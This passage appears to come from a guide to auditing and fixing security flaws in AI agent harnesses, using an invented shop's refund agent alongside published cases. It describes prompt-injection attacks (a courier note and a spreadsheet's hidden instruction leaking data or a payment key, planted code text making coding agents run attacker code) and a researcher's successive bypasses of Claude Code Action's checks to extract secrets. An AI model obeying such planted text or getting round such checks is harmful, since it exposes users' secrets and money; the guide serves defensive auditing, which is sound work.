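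AIVSS doesn't solve the problem of rating an attack that works once in 20 attempts either. OWASP acknowledges that assessors must consider probability when they rate agents, but the formula has no input for a measured success rate. An unpredictable agent gets a higher score, even if its unpredictability makes the attack fail 19 times out of 20.

AIVSS scores also cluster at the top of the scale. In OWASP's first eight worked examples, CVSS rates three flaws critical, three high and two medium, while AIVSS rates seven critical and one high. OWASP advises treating scores within the same severity level as equivalent, so AIVSS would give an owner with those eight flaws little help in deciding which to repair first.

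For now, auditors would do better to use the ten factors to guide their description of the impact, and to report the CVSS vector, the success rate and any chains separately. OWASP is also working on a decision-tree method called SSVC, which produces decisions instead of numeric scores. CISA already publishes SSVC answers for some flaws. For CVE-2026-53854, it recorded no known exploitation, no easy way to automate the attack, and partial technical impact.

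### Reading a published report

A reader who wants to know how much a published report proves should look for five things:

- The commit reviewed. CertiK's report on OpenClaw uses information available before 18 March 2026, so it can't cover the Claw Chain flaws, which Cyera disclosed in May. ClawBeat's summary of the Trail of Bits audit names the releases that contain the fixes, but those releases may also include code that the engineers never saw.
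- The days spent, and by how many people. "No critical findings" means much less after three days than after six weeks.
- The exclusions, such as plugins, cloud settings or attacks by staff. 360 states that it covered OpenClaw and ten derivative products. Someone who uses only one of those products needs to know which parts of it the researchers examined.
- The invariants examined without findings. A list of 24 vulnerabilities doesn't tell a reader whether anyone checked that revoked users lose access. A coverage table does.
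- Who paid, and whether the client could remove findings or change ratings before publication.

A report can still be correct if the code's owner paid for it, and owners often have to pay to get anyone to spend weeks on their code. Unpaid researchers have interests too. OpenClaw's founder calls every CVE against the project "a career trophy".

A total that includes withdrawn advisories can count the same flaw twice. For example, GitHub's advisory database contains two entries for CVE-2026-53854, one of which GitHub withdrew as a duplicate on 18 June 2026.

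## Designing the fix

A finding identifies a broken invariant and one path that breaks it, but programmers can usually fix the problem in several ways. They can block the input the auditors used, repair the path it took, move the check to a point that every path crosses, or remove the capability. The table applies each option to the fictional shop, where Dan received Ana's refund by copying her display name.

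| Repair | Cost | Function lost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the input: refuse a display name that another customer has | An hour | Two customers named Ana Silva can't both use their name | Customers who already share a name; a change to Ana's bank details after the approval |
| Repair the path: the refund function finds the bank account by customer number | A day | None | Retries, and any other code that still pays by name |
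| Move the check: one function holds the payment key and pays only the account Ben approved | About a week, plus a new approval for every refund already waiting | A customer who changes her bank details waits for a second approval | Mistakes in that function or by Ben; theft of the key |
| Remove the capability: Ben pays refunds on the payment company's website | Little programming, but an hour of Ben's day | Automatic refunds | Ben's typing errors; false information in the agent's summary |

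Blocking an input works only if the programmers can list every input with the same effect. If `find_by_name` ignores capitalization and the new check on the profile page doesn't, Dan can call himself "ana silva" and the attack will still work.

Repairing only one path makes the auditors' reproduction fail, so the finding looks closed even if another path still has the flaw. With such a repair, the first payment would go to Ana. But if that request never reached the payment company, the retry worker would call the old `send` function, which would look up the name and pay Dan. Microsoft (2026) found a similar gap in Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent automatically on GitHub projects. The action could remove secrets from the environment of the shell commands it started, but the agent's file-reading tool lacked this protection and could read the project's API key.

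A mistake in a central check affects every refund. But auditors have only one function to read, and the check covers new kinds of refund without programmers having to remember to add it.

A fix can remove a capability without removing the whole feature. If most of the shop's customers pay by card, the shop could limit the agent to reversing the original card payment, which leaves no destination account for anyone to get wrong. Ben would handle refunds for customers who paid by bank transfer or have since closed their card.

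The shop can also use different repairs at different times. It could turn off the agent's ability to issue refunds this afternoon, have Ben pay refunds by hand for a week, and restore the agent's ability once the central check is ready.

### What prompts and training can do

Changing the model would not fix the refund defect, because the model's tool call was correct. Owners are more likely to try a new prompt for a defect like the one involving the courier's delivery note, which leads the agent to send out Carol's phone number.

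Suppose the attack works once in 20 attempts, and a stricter system prompt reduces this to once in 200. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can send three tickets a day needs about 200 days instead of 20 for a 95% chance of success. I3 is still false, because the prompt only changes how likely each output is, and the harness will send Carol's number to the courier whenever the model outputs an instruction to do so.

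The new rate may not last either. CAISI's testers restored a high success rate against an improved model by writing new attacks. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes how text planted in a library's source code led Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's code when they were using 2026 models with automatic approval.

Lowering the rate is still worthwhile. It gives the programmers more time to build a proper repair, and the shop has many more chances to notice something wrong over 200 days of suspicious tickets. It also reduces mistakes that nobody is trying to cause. If the agent misreads one honest ticket in 200 instead of one in 20, the shop has a tenth of the trouble, and no attacker is adapting to the change. For some decisions, such as whether Ana dropped the kettle herself, a better rate is all the owner can get, because no invariant can settle the question.

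A stricter prompt can also make the agent refuse honest customers, so the shop should measure refusals before and after the change. The auditors keep the finding open in their report and record the new rate with it.

### The refund repair in code

The shop chooses the central check. In this simplified version, `require` stops the function and returns the single word "refused" if its condition is false:

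```python
def prepare(session, order_id, amount, currency):
    order = orders.get(order_id)
    require(order.owner_id == session.customer_id)          # 1
    account = bank_accounts.current(order.owner_id)         # 2
    return refunds.save(order.id, order.owner_id,           # 3
                        account, amount, currency)

def approve(staff, refund_id):
    refund = refunds.get(refund_id)
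    require(may_approve(staff.id))
    if staff.confirms(refund):                              # 4
        approvals.save(refund, staff.id)                    # 5

def execute(refund_id):
    refund, approver_id = approvals.get(refund_id)
    require(may_approve(approver_id))                       # 6
    require(may_receive(refund.owner_id, refund.order_id))  # 7
    require(unchanged(refund))                              # 8
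    payment_company.pay(refund, reference=refund_id)        # 9
```

Lines 2 to 5 restore the part of I2 that Dan broke. Line 2 finds the bank account by customer number instead of by name. Each account entry has a permanent identifier and never changes, so if Ana enters new bank details, the shop creates a new entry. Line 3 stores the complete refund record, line 4 shows it to Ben, including the account number, and line 5 saves what he approved. When the model later requests the payment, its tool call contains only the refund's identifier and has no field for another account or amount.

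Line 9 restores the other part of I2, that a refund happens once. Every attempt at a given refund carries the same reference number, and the payment company pays only the first request with that number. Many payment companies offer this, but the shop has to check that the company keeps the number on record for longer than the retry worker keeps trying.

Lines 1 and 7 enforce I1. The old code already had the check in line 1. Line 7 is new and fixes the retry worker, which used to pay customers whose accounts the shop had frozen in the meantime.

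Line 6 is stricter than I1 or I2 requires. It stops a refund if Ben has lost his role since approving it, even though many businesses would honour his decision. The shop accepts this because another employee can approve the refund again in a minute, while money sent on a dismissed employee's approval may be hard to recover.

Line 8 refuses the refund if the order's owner or bank account differs from the stored record. Ana could still change her details between lines 8 and 9, but line 9 pays the stored account without looking anything up, so the money goes to the account Ben agreed to. The plain refusal message also fixes the I3 violation, in which error messages leaked Carol's name.

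The programmers then have to delete the old `send` function and make the retry worker call `execute`. They should also move the payment key into a separate process that runs only this code. Otherwise, a script could take the key and skip all nine lines. Approvals already in the database contain only names, so Ben has to approve those refunds again.

Retries can still leave the shop's log wrong. Suppose the payment company pays Ana, its response gets lost, and the shop freezes her account before the next attempt. Line 7 refuses the retry, so the log shows the refund as refused even though Ana received it. The shop should ask the payment company what happened to that reference number before it records a result.

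The repair also doesn't help if somebody breaks into Ana's profile and changes her bank details before the agent prepares the refund. Line 2 would pick up the new details, so Ben would see the thief's account number and have no reason to doubt it. I2 would hold, but Ana would still lose her money. Showing Ben the date the details last changed would give him a chance to catch the fraud.

### Three patches to Claude Code Action

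Elad Meged, an engineer at the security firm Novee, reported flaws in Claude Code Action in 2026 after testing it on Anthropic's own GitHub project with the default settings. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he says that Anthropic patched each flaw he reported, and that each patch moved the line between what the harness treated as safe and unsafe. The new line gave him a good idea of where to look next.

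Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, describes three successive flaws. The first bypassed 23 checks on the text of commands. Anthropic then removed the agent's access to the shell, but the researcher, Meged, extracted secrets using file-reading commands that needed no approval. After the next patch, he extracted them through a public website.

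Meged traces all three to the same weakness. One part of the harness labels something as safe, and a later part relies on that label where it no longer holds. For example, a command that only reads a file is harmless until the harness publishes the output. He proposes that each part check safety again at the point of use, much as line 7 does in the shop.

He says Anthropic's fixes "weren't inadequate or lazy", that each one closed the specific hole, and that his attacks became harder to detect with each round. Anthropic paid him a bounty every time, and he thinks that was right. But he objects that paying for each bypass treats every report as a separate bug and implies that the company considers the matter closed, when the same researcher keeps getting in through the same weakness.

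According to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on Meged's Black Hat talk, Anthropic at first considered the unrestricted file reading outside its threat model because it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier. But the company said it would be interested in a way to steal data. Meged then used the file reading to steal secrets, and Anthropic patched the route he had used. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that Anthropic released several patches and assigned a CVE number.

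The patches are good evidence that the flaws were real. The explanation for why new ones kept appearing is Meged's own, and his firm sells automated penetration testing. It is persuasive, but where the secrets were kept probably mattered as much as the labels. Anthropic removed a serious capability after the first report, but the later attacks still stole secrets because the agent could still read them. Keeping credentials away from the agent, as NVIDIA recommends, would probably have made all three flaws much less useful to attackers.

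Google responded differently to Meged's report on Gemini CLI, its coding agent. According to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), Gemini CLI used to trust its working folder whenever it ran without a person present, and loaded settings from that folder even if a stranger had supplied them. In the mode that approves every action automatically, it also ignored the operator's detailed list of permitted commands. Since version 0.39.1, it loads a folder's settings only if the operator has explicitly trusted that folder, and it enforces the list even when it approves every action automatically. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0.

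Meged praises Google for calling its advisory an "Update to the Trust Model", a title he says presents the problem as structural. The copy in OSV has a more ordinary title, but its text describes a change in what the software trusts. Because of this change, automated workflows that relied on the old behaviour stop loading their settings, and some that relied on the ignored list may fail without an error message.

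Google's new rule also depends on operators reading the instructions. Those who process strangers' files should first harden their workflow and then set a variable that marks the folder as trusted. An operator rushing to get a broken workflow running again could set the variable without doing the hardening, and would then load strangers' settings as before.

OpenAI's flaw was in a workflow whose two stages shared a folder. The first stage could write instructions there, and the second, which had more authority, loaded them as trusted. Witts reports that OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs. This removes the shared folder, so nobody has to keep a complete list of which files in it need protection.

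### Repairing a whole class of flaws

CISA similarly argues for eliminating whole types of vulnerability in software in general. A repair that does this also removes bugs that nobody has found yet. CISA's review of vulnerabilities in the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, published in August 2026, covers a small set of coding errors that attackers exploit year after year, including path traversal (using a file path to get out of a permitted folder) and broken access control. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belong to types that have been on a list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses nearly every year since 2019.

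The review shows that patching bugs individually hasn't eliminated these types of bug, but it is weaker evidence that eliminating them is practical. Removing memory errors, for example, can mean rewriting a large program in another language over several years. Help Net Security also points out that the review doesn't explain why years of voluntary pledges by software companies have achieved so little. CISA doesn't suggest that anyone stop patching in the meantime. Its announcement, reproduced in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, also asks organisations to prioritise flaws that attackers already exploit.

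OpenClaw has tried this kind of repair on its file access. Many programs check a path by testing whether its text begins with the name of the permitted folder. That test fails even in simple cases. If the permitted folder is `/work/ana`, the test also accepts `/work/ana-old/key`. It also can't detect a symbolic link that an attacker changes after the check. Every programmer who writes such a test has to avoid these mistakes.

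The maintainers had tried sharing the checks before. GitLab's *GHSA-3pxq-f3cp-jmxp* (2026) describes a fix from early March that gave the same protection to files saved by the browser tool and to several related ways of writing files. The flaws of late March and April were in file code that this fix didn't cover. The repository for a general library, fs-safe, dates from 5 May, according to Ecosyste.ms (2026).

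A program using fs-safe names a permitted folder once and makes all its file requests through the resulting object. To read a file, the library opens it, refuses symbolic links where the operating system allows this, and confirms that the open file is the one the path refers to before returning any contents. OpenClaw's introduction to the library warns that after a call to some functions, such as the test for whether a file exists, a later operation may reach a different file. A programmer who runs that test and then opens the file by other means can therefore still create a check-to-use gap.

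According to OpenClaw's *Secure file operations*, the operations that now go through fs-safe include reading and writing files, unpacking archives, and handling temporary folders, stored settings and secret files. The strongest protection against races needs a helper program for each operating system. When the helper is missing, OpenClaw by default falls back to weaker methods for many operations. Operators who want it to refuse those operations instead have to change a setting.

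OpenClaw's documentation advises plugins to use the fs-safe library or OpenClaw's own helpers for any path that comes from a message or a model, but this is only guidance. *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading*, a post online by mid-May, describes the next step as making use of the library the expected pattern for plugins on ClawHub, OpenClaw's plugin marketplace. Bypassing the library would eventually count against a plugin's trust rating. Neither step would confine a hostile plugin that is allowed to run shell commands, and OpenClaw says that fs-safe is not a sandbox.

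The same post announced a plan to move sessions, transcripts, scheduled jobs and plugin data from loose files into a database, on the principle that the safest file operation is one the program never makes. OpenClaw 2.0 has since carried out part of this plan by moving sessions into SQLite, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review*.

OpenClaw has also moved its check on web addresses. It used to look up an address, confirm that it was public, and then look it up again when fetching the page. An attacker who controlled the address could change the answer between the two lookups and direct the request to a private machine. A component called Proxyline now sends ordinary network requests through a proxy that the operator chooses, which can check the destination as the connection opens. Proxyline does no blocking itself, so it adds no protection if the operator's proxy has no rules. Programs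 that OpenClaw starts separately can still bypass the proxy.

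## Verifying the fix and releasing it

The invented shop's programmers now report that they have fixed the refund defect. In a fix review, the auditors check that the fix removes the defect and its variants, which are other paths in the same system with the same underlying flaw. They also look for new defects, because the fix is new code that nobody has audited.

In *After the Audit*, the audit firm 0xMacro asks clients to put their fixes in a separate branch (a parallel copy of the code) that contains no other changes. Its price includes up to one day of fix review for each week of the audit. The separate branch saves reviewers a lot of reading, because a release can mix security fixes with thousands of other changes, as OpenClaw 2026.8.1 does.

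### Reading the change

The auditors compare the code before and after the repair to check whether the new code enforces the invariant or only stops their reproduction of the violation. Most of the changes are good. The old `send` function is gone, the retry worker calls `execute`, and one separate process holds the payment key.

Then they notice that `execute` receives only a refund's identifier. The old refund function compared the order's owner with the signed-in customer just before paying. The repair moved that comparison to `prepare`, so the harness no longer checks who is asking for the payment. If the model outputs the identifier of Ana's refund while working on Dan's ticket, the harness pays Ana.

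The money goes to the account Ben approved, so I2 holds, but Dan has no permission to trigger Ana's refund, so I1 fails. This could cost the shop money if Ana had accepted a new kettle instead and Ben's approval was still in the database. The programmers add a check:

```python
def execute(customer_id, refund_id):
    refund, approver_id = approvals.get(refund_id)
    require(customer_id == refund.owner_id)
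    # lines 6 to 9 as before
```

The harness takes `customer_id` from the login and stores it with each request it queues, so that the retry worker can pass it on.

Repairs often break something. In an October 2026 post, *Your AI agent fixed the bug, but what else did it change?*, Trail of Bits describes a review of every patch its engineers had written and maintainers had merged under Patch the Planet. The firm confirmed 21 regressions (new defects in behaviour that used to work) from over 130 patches, or about one for every six patches. Sixteen broke a function, four broke builds or tests, and one made the software slower. Unlike the shop's repair, none removed a security protection.

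Patches written by language models may need even more checking. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gave models partly wrong information about each flaw. On average, only 26% of their patches removed the vulnerability without weakening security elsewhere or wrongly changing the application. According to eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, about 37.5% of the patches that resolved the original vulnerability were fragile, because they added defensive checks but left the underlying weakness in place.

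Trail of Bits says this benchmark misrepresents AI patching, but the two companies' figures aren't directly comparable. The Trail of Bits patches had already passed review by an engineer and a maintainer. The firm also doesn't count incomplete fixes as regressions, so its figure doesn't measure how many patches failed to fix the original flaw.

### Proving that the patch made the difference

The auditors next run their reproduction on the original and patched code. Trail of Bits recommends a third run and calls the procedure a three-arm proof. The original code must fail the test, the patched code must pass it, and the code must fail again after the tester removes the patch. The third run rules out other explanations for the pass, such as a change in the test database between the first two runs. The firm also requires the tester to use a running copy of the software through the same interfaces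 as a real user, and otherwise treats the result as inconclusive.

The shop's tool call used to name an order, an amount, a currency and an account, but now it contains only the refund's identifier. If the tester's reproduction sent the old call to the new harness, the harness would reject it as malformed, and the test would seem to pass because Dan would receive nothing. The scripted model therefore has to use each version's format, and the test should pass only if £39 reaches the account that Ben approved for Ana.

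Tests that the programmers have already seen are weaker evidence that a fix works, because it is easy to write code that passes a known test and does little else. *CVE Bench* (giovannigatti), a benchmark for patches written by AI agents, keeps the security tests hidden until the agent has finished. Auditors can likewise withhold a few of their tests until the fix is ready.

Even a thorough test suite doesn't replace reading the code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed AI patches for ordinary software issues and would not have merged many of those that passed the benchmark's tests.

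### Searching for variants

The refund defect arose because the harness looks up customers by name, which another customer can copy. The auditors therefore search for every remaining use of `find_by_name` and find one in the function that emails refund receipts. If Dan copies Ana's name, her refund now goes to the right account, but the receipt, with her address and order, goes to Dan. This violates I3, and a test that checks only payments would not detect it.

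A search for the function's name also misses variants that use a different identifier. For example, the courier's plugin finds customers by phone number. Phone companies reassign numbers, so a new customer could match the previous holder's record without doing anything wrong.

Trail of Bits found language models especially effective at this search. OpenAI describes a process that gives each past vulnerability to a separate run of Codex, which looks for the same flaw elsewhere. The shop's auditors could do the same with their own findings and require a failing test for each candidate.

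### Five tests for the refund repair

The auditors now rerun their scripted-model tests and add new ones for the repair. The table shows the results for the old code, the first version of the repair, and the version with the extra check.

| Test | What the tester does | Old code | First repair | Corrected repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed customer | Gives Dan the name Ana Silva after Ben approves Ana's refund | Dan receives £39 | Ana receives £39 | Ana receives £39 |
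| Changed amount | Has the scripted model ask for £390 after Ben approves £39 | Refused | Ana receives £39, because the harness ignores the extra field | Ana receives £39 |
| Repeated execution | Drops the connection after the payment service has paid, then runs the retry worker | Ana receives £39 twice | Ana receives £39 once | Ana receives £39 once |
| Request through a sub-agent | Has a sub-agent working on Dan's ticket request Ana's approved refund | Refused | Ana receives £39 | Refused |
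| Approver removed while the task waits | Drops the first request before payment, removes Ben's role, then runs the retry worker | Ana receives £39 | Refused | Refused |

The old code already passed the tests for a changed amount and for a request through a sub-agent. Those tests are still worth running because they check that the fix hasn't broken behaviour that worked, and the sub-agent test confirms the regression the auditors found by reading. The old code's result in the last row was not a violation, because the shop adopted that rule only with the repair.

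The test of repeated execution relies on a fake payment service that pays each reference number only once. The auditors should confirm in the company's documentation that the real service does the same for as long as the retry worker keeps trying, and repeat the test in the company's test environment if it has one.

Testers also need to know why the system refused an action. A November 2026 Trail of Bits checklist for cryptocurrency wallets tells them to identify the control they expect to block an action, keep evidence that it did, and confirm that a blocked withdrawal can't go through later. For the shop, the log should show that the refund in the last row failed because of the check on Ben's role, not because, for example, the test database was offline. The tester should then let the retry worker run again and confirm that the refund is still blocked.

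### Retesting with the real model

The refund defect didn't depend on deceiving the model, so testing with the real model mainly checks whether the agent can use the changed tool. Other repairs need to be tested more times. Suppose the spreadsheet with the hidden instruction made the agent reveal the payment key in 20% of attempts, and the programmers say they have moved the key out of the agent's reach. The auditors repeat the attack 14 times, and it fails every time.

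If the success rate were still 20% and the attempts were independent, the chance of 14 failures in a row would be 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. With 13 failures it would be 5.5%, so 14 is the smallest number that brings the chance below the usual 5% threshold. For an earlier success rate p, the number of failures needed is the first whole number n for which

(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Success rate before the repair | Failures in a row needed |
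|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

These numbers show only that the attack success rate has fallen. If the fix had only halved the rate to 10%, 14 attack attempts in a row would all fail 23% of the time. After 14 failures and no successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 19%.

The 20% is an estimate. Suppose it came from four successes in 20 attempts before the repair, followed by 14 failures after it. If the repair had changed nothing, the chance that all four successes would fall among the first 20 of the 34 attempts is 10%. The auditors would need 21 failures in a row after the repair to bring this below 5%. They could also run more attempts on the old version to better estimate the original rate.

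An invariant such as "scripts receive no credentials" also needs a test of the code, because the model may not have followed the hidden instruction in any of the 14 attempts, perhaps after a change to the system prompt. The auditors therefore rerun the scripted-model test that lists everything a script can reach. If the key appears in the old version's list but not in the new one's, the fix has changed what a script can reach, regardless of what the model does. The auditors then read the code that starts scripts to check for other routes to the key.

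### Honest refunds

The repaired version refuses refunds in new situations, so the auditors also run both versions with the real model on a set of honest tickets and compare how many refunds succeed. The set should include the cases the repair affects, such as two customers both named Ana Silva, a customer who changes her bank details after approval, and a refund Ben approved before the update.

The new one-word refusals may cause some legitimate refunds to fail, because they don't indicate when the model has mistyped an order number. If fewer legitimate refunds now succeed, the programmers could change the refusal to "no such order on this account", provided it is the same whether the order doesn't exist or belongs to someone else.

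### The released build and older versions

So far the auditors have tested a branch, but customers use the code running on the shop's servers. The retry worker is a separate process that may have started weeks ago, and it will keep running the old code until somebody restarts it. The auditors therefore check the commit identifier of each running process. They also repeat the renamed-customer test on a copy of the released build with the shop's real settings, since a setting could switch the new code off.

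Maintainers have to merge a fix and then release it, and many fixes never get through both steps. By early November 2026, maintainers had merged 472 patches from Trail of Bits, which covered 23% of the issues the firm had reported through Patch the Planet.

Suppliers that support several versions have to backport a fix, which means adapting it to older code. A supported version can still lack many fixes. Trail of Bits counted known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel that developers had fixed in a newer supported branch but not in an older one. In September 2026 there were 2,006 in the oldest supported branch, 5.10, and 337 in 6.18. The firm says the counts are approximate and don't measure how many flaws an attacker could exploit.

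If the shop's harness provider also supports an older version, as OpenClaw does with its LTS release, the auditors should run the same tests on that version. The older code may call a payment function that the newer version no longer has, so a patch that applies without errors may still leave that path open.

### Status labels

The auditors finish the fix review by giving each finding a status. Firms use slightly different words, but most labels correspond to one of these four:

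| Label | Meaning | Example in the invented shop |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The auditors tested the change and found no remaining path to the violation | Refunds and receipts both use the customer number |
| Partly resolved | The change closes some paths and leaves others | Refunds reach the right account, but receipts still go to whoever has the name |
| Unresolved | The violation can still happen | A stricter prompt makes the delivery-note attack rarer, but it still works |
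| Risk accepted | The violation can still happen, and the owner has decided to live with it | The owner knows about the delivery-note attack and keeps the courier feature on until January |

Many public fix reviews concern blockchain software. *Orbit Security Assessment by Trail of Bits*, a forum post about a platform where several people must approve a transaction, lists 23 findings. Both medium-severity findings were resolved, as was one of the two high-severity findings. The other was partially resolved, and anyone relying on the platform would need the full report to learn what remains unfixed.

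The illustrative report in Trail of Bits' *Every part of the report does a job* includes the fix review with the findings. Two of its findings are labeled "Fixed" with a version number, and a third is labeled "Open · risk accepted". An operator can compare the version number with the version they run.

CyStack's *Status* uses "won't fix" for a flaw the customer decides to leave, which is blunter than "risk accepted" and perhaps clearer. It also uses "false positive" for a report that turns out to be wrong. Auditors should keep that label separate from "fixed", or a reader may think a repair exists.

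The record of an accepted risk should include who accepted it, why, and when to reconsider it. In the shop, the owner would be accepting a risk to Carol's phone number, and Carol has no say in the decision.

Owners and auditors sometimes disagree about a finding's status. Under a fix-review procedure listed in Agentpedia, the reviewer should show the developer the specific lines of code that leave the finding open. The reviewer should also not accept a commit message as proof of a fix, since it only records what its author intended.

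### Two projects that checked their own claims

Developers also assign these labels to their own work. *EverythingOS* is an open-source framework for systems with several agents. Its developer, noisyloop, reports that a recheck of the project's threat model found unresolved items marked "resolved", which were then downgraded.

The most serious open issue is that the agents aren't isolated from each other. They all share one process and its memory, so a compromised agent could interfere with the others. The code contains a component called `IsolatedAgentRunner`, but the program never calls it. A search of the code for an isolation feature would still find it, and a test of that component alone might well pass.

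EverythingOS now blocks a code change unless every item marked as done in the threat model is supported by a test or an audit statement. This is a good rule, but it would be stronger if each test had to go through the running system. The documentation still needs work. Its developer section says that a compromised agent "physically cannot" use channels it hasn't declared, which is hard to reconcile with the shared memory that the security engineering section describes.

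Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* describes software that adds policy checks, identities and execution limits to agents. Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) assesses version 1.1.0 of the toolkit against ten risks on an OWASP list. It rates nine of the risks as partly covered and none as fully mitigated. The tenth, model theft, is out of scope because the toolkit doesn't host models.

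For six of the ten risks, the toolkit has detectors that its main enforcement path doesn't use. One detector looks for prompt injections, but none of the adapters that connect the toolkit to agent frameworks calls it before an action. Another function measures how far an agent's output has drifted from a baseline but always lets the output through. Microsoft's default security log for the toolkit also stores the full parameters of every tool call, including any passwords, so Microsoft lists the log as a likely source of leaks.

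Microsoft labels the document an internal self-assessment, not an outside audit. Its admissions of gaps are fairly credible because a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own product, and because the document cites lines of code. Its claims of partial coverage need more checking. The assessment dates from April 2026, so later versions of the product may have connected some of the detectors.

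Outside assessments can be limited too. 7ASecurity examined Super Tanks, an agent-governance project, mainly through its documentation and source files, with only "limited source-code confirmation". An operator who sees "independently reviewed" should find out whether anybody ran the software.

### When to publish an advisory

The invented shop runs one copy of its own software, so every customer gets the fix at the same moment without installing anything. The shop still needs to find out whether anyone lost money. Its own log can't show this, so the shop has to compare the bank accounts in the payment company's records with the accounts of the people who placed the orders.

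If the flaw is in the harness provider's product, other businesses have it too. Publishing an advisory early helps attackers, but delaying it leaves operators unaware of a flaw that someone else may find. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives a supplier 90 days to release a patch. If the supplier meets that deadline, the firm publishes the details 30 days after the patch. It may grant another 14 days on request, in which case it publishes on day 104. It can also publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair is unusually complex.

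Under these rules, users have more time to install a patch if the provider meets the first deadline. A patch released on day 89 gives them 30 days before the details become public, while one released on day 103, under the extension, gives them one day. With open-source software, attackers can often work out the flaw from the patch, so maintainers should release a fix soon after merging it.

The law can also set a deadline. Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers who learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product have 24 hours to make a first report. Pixee's *Weekly Security Briefings* note that this requirement took effect on 11 September 2026. The report goes to the authorities, so it doesn't require manufacturers to publish the details before a patch exists.

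### Users who do not update

A patch protects only those who install it, and many operators deliberately stay on one version because an update might break something that works. Backslash Security listed changes to trust boundaries in OpenAI's Codex CLI between 30 April and 18 June 2026. Before version 0.128.0, for example, the tool automatically approved commands beginning with `git -C`, which makes the version-control program Git work in a different folder. Anyone still on an earlier version has that automatic approval.

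Suppliers can make updating easier by releasing security fixes separately from new features. For operators who can't update yet, the advisory should describe a workaround, such as switching off the refund tool. A provider that runs part of the system on its own servers can also refuse connections from versions with a serious flaw. This is disruptive, so the provider should warn operators first and tell them which version will work.

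### Which changes need a new review

A fix review applies to one version of the system. The shop doesn't have to repeat the whole audit after every change, but some changes affect the reasons for a "holds" entry in the coverage table.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Hostile-content tests and honest tickets with the real model. Scripted-model results remain valid if the harness hasn't changed |
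| New tool or plugin | A review of its paths against every invariant, with a new row in the coverage table |
| New permission or role | A review of every path the role can start, including sub-agents and tasks already waiting |
| New default setting | Tests on a fresh installation and on an upgraded one, which may have kept the old setting |
| Change in an outside service | The tests that rely on that service, such as the one for repeated refunds |

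A new model can also require changes to the harness, for instance when its provider uses a different format for tool calls. The shop should then rerun the scripted-model tests too.

Projects can write such triggers into their own documents. SharedOS's *Threat model* calls for a review whenever developers add a new type of resource, an external connector, a way to delegate work, an authentication scheme or a link to a scheduler. It doesn't list a new model as a trigger. That is reasonable because SharedOS aims to prevent model output from ever creating authority, but a new model would still affect how often the agent makes mistakes within its permissions.

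The shop should watch for changes in outside services because they can break an invariant even when nobody has touched the code. In the October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the attacker used an Ethereum feature that gives other code control of a wallet through a signed standing instruction. Trail of Bits warns that monitoring designed to detect transfers and ownership changes can miss such an instruction until the money moves. It recommends that one person be responsible for reviewing signing systems on a schedule and after any change to the supported protocols, wallets or signing services.
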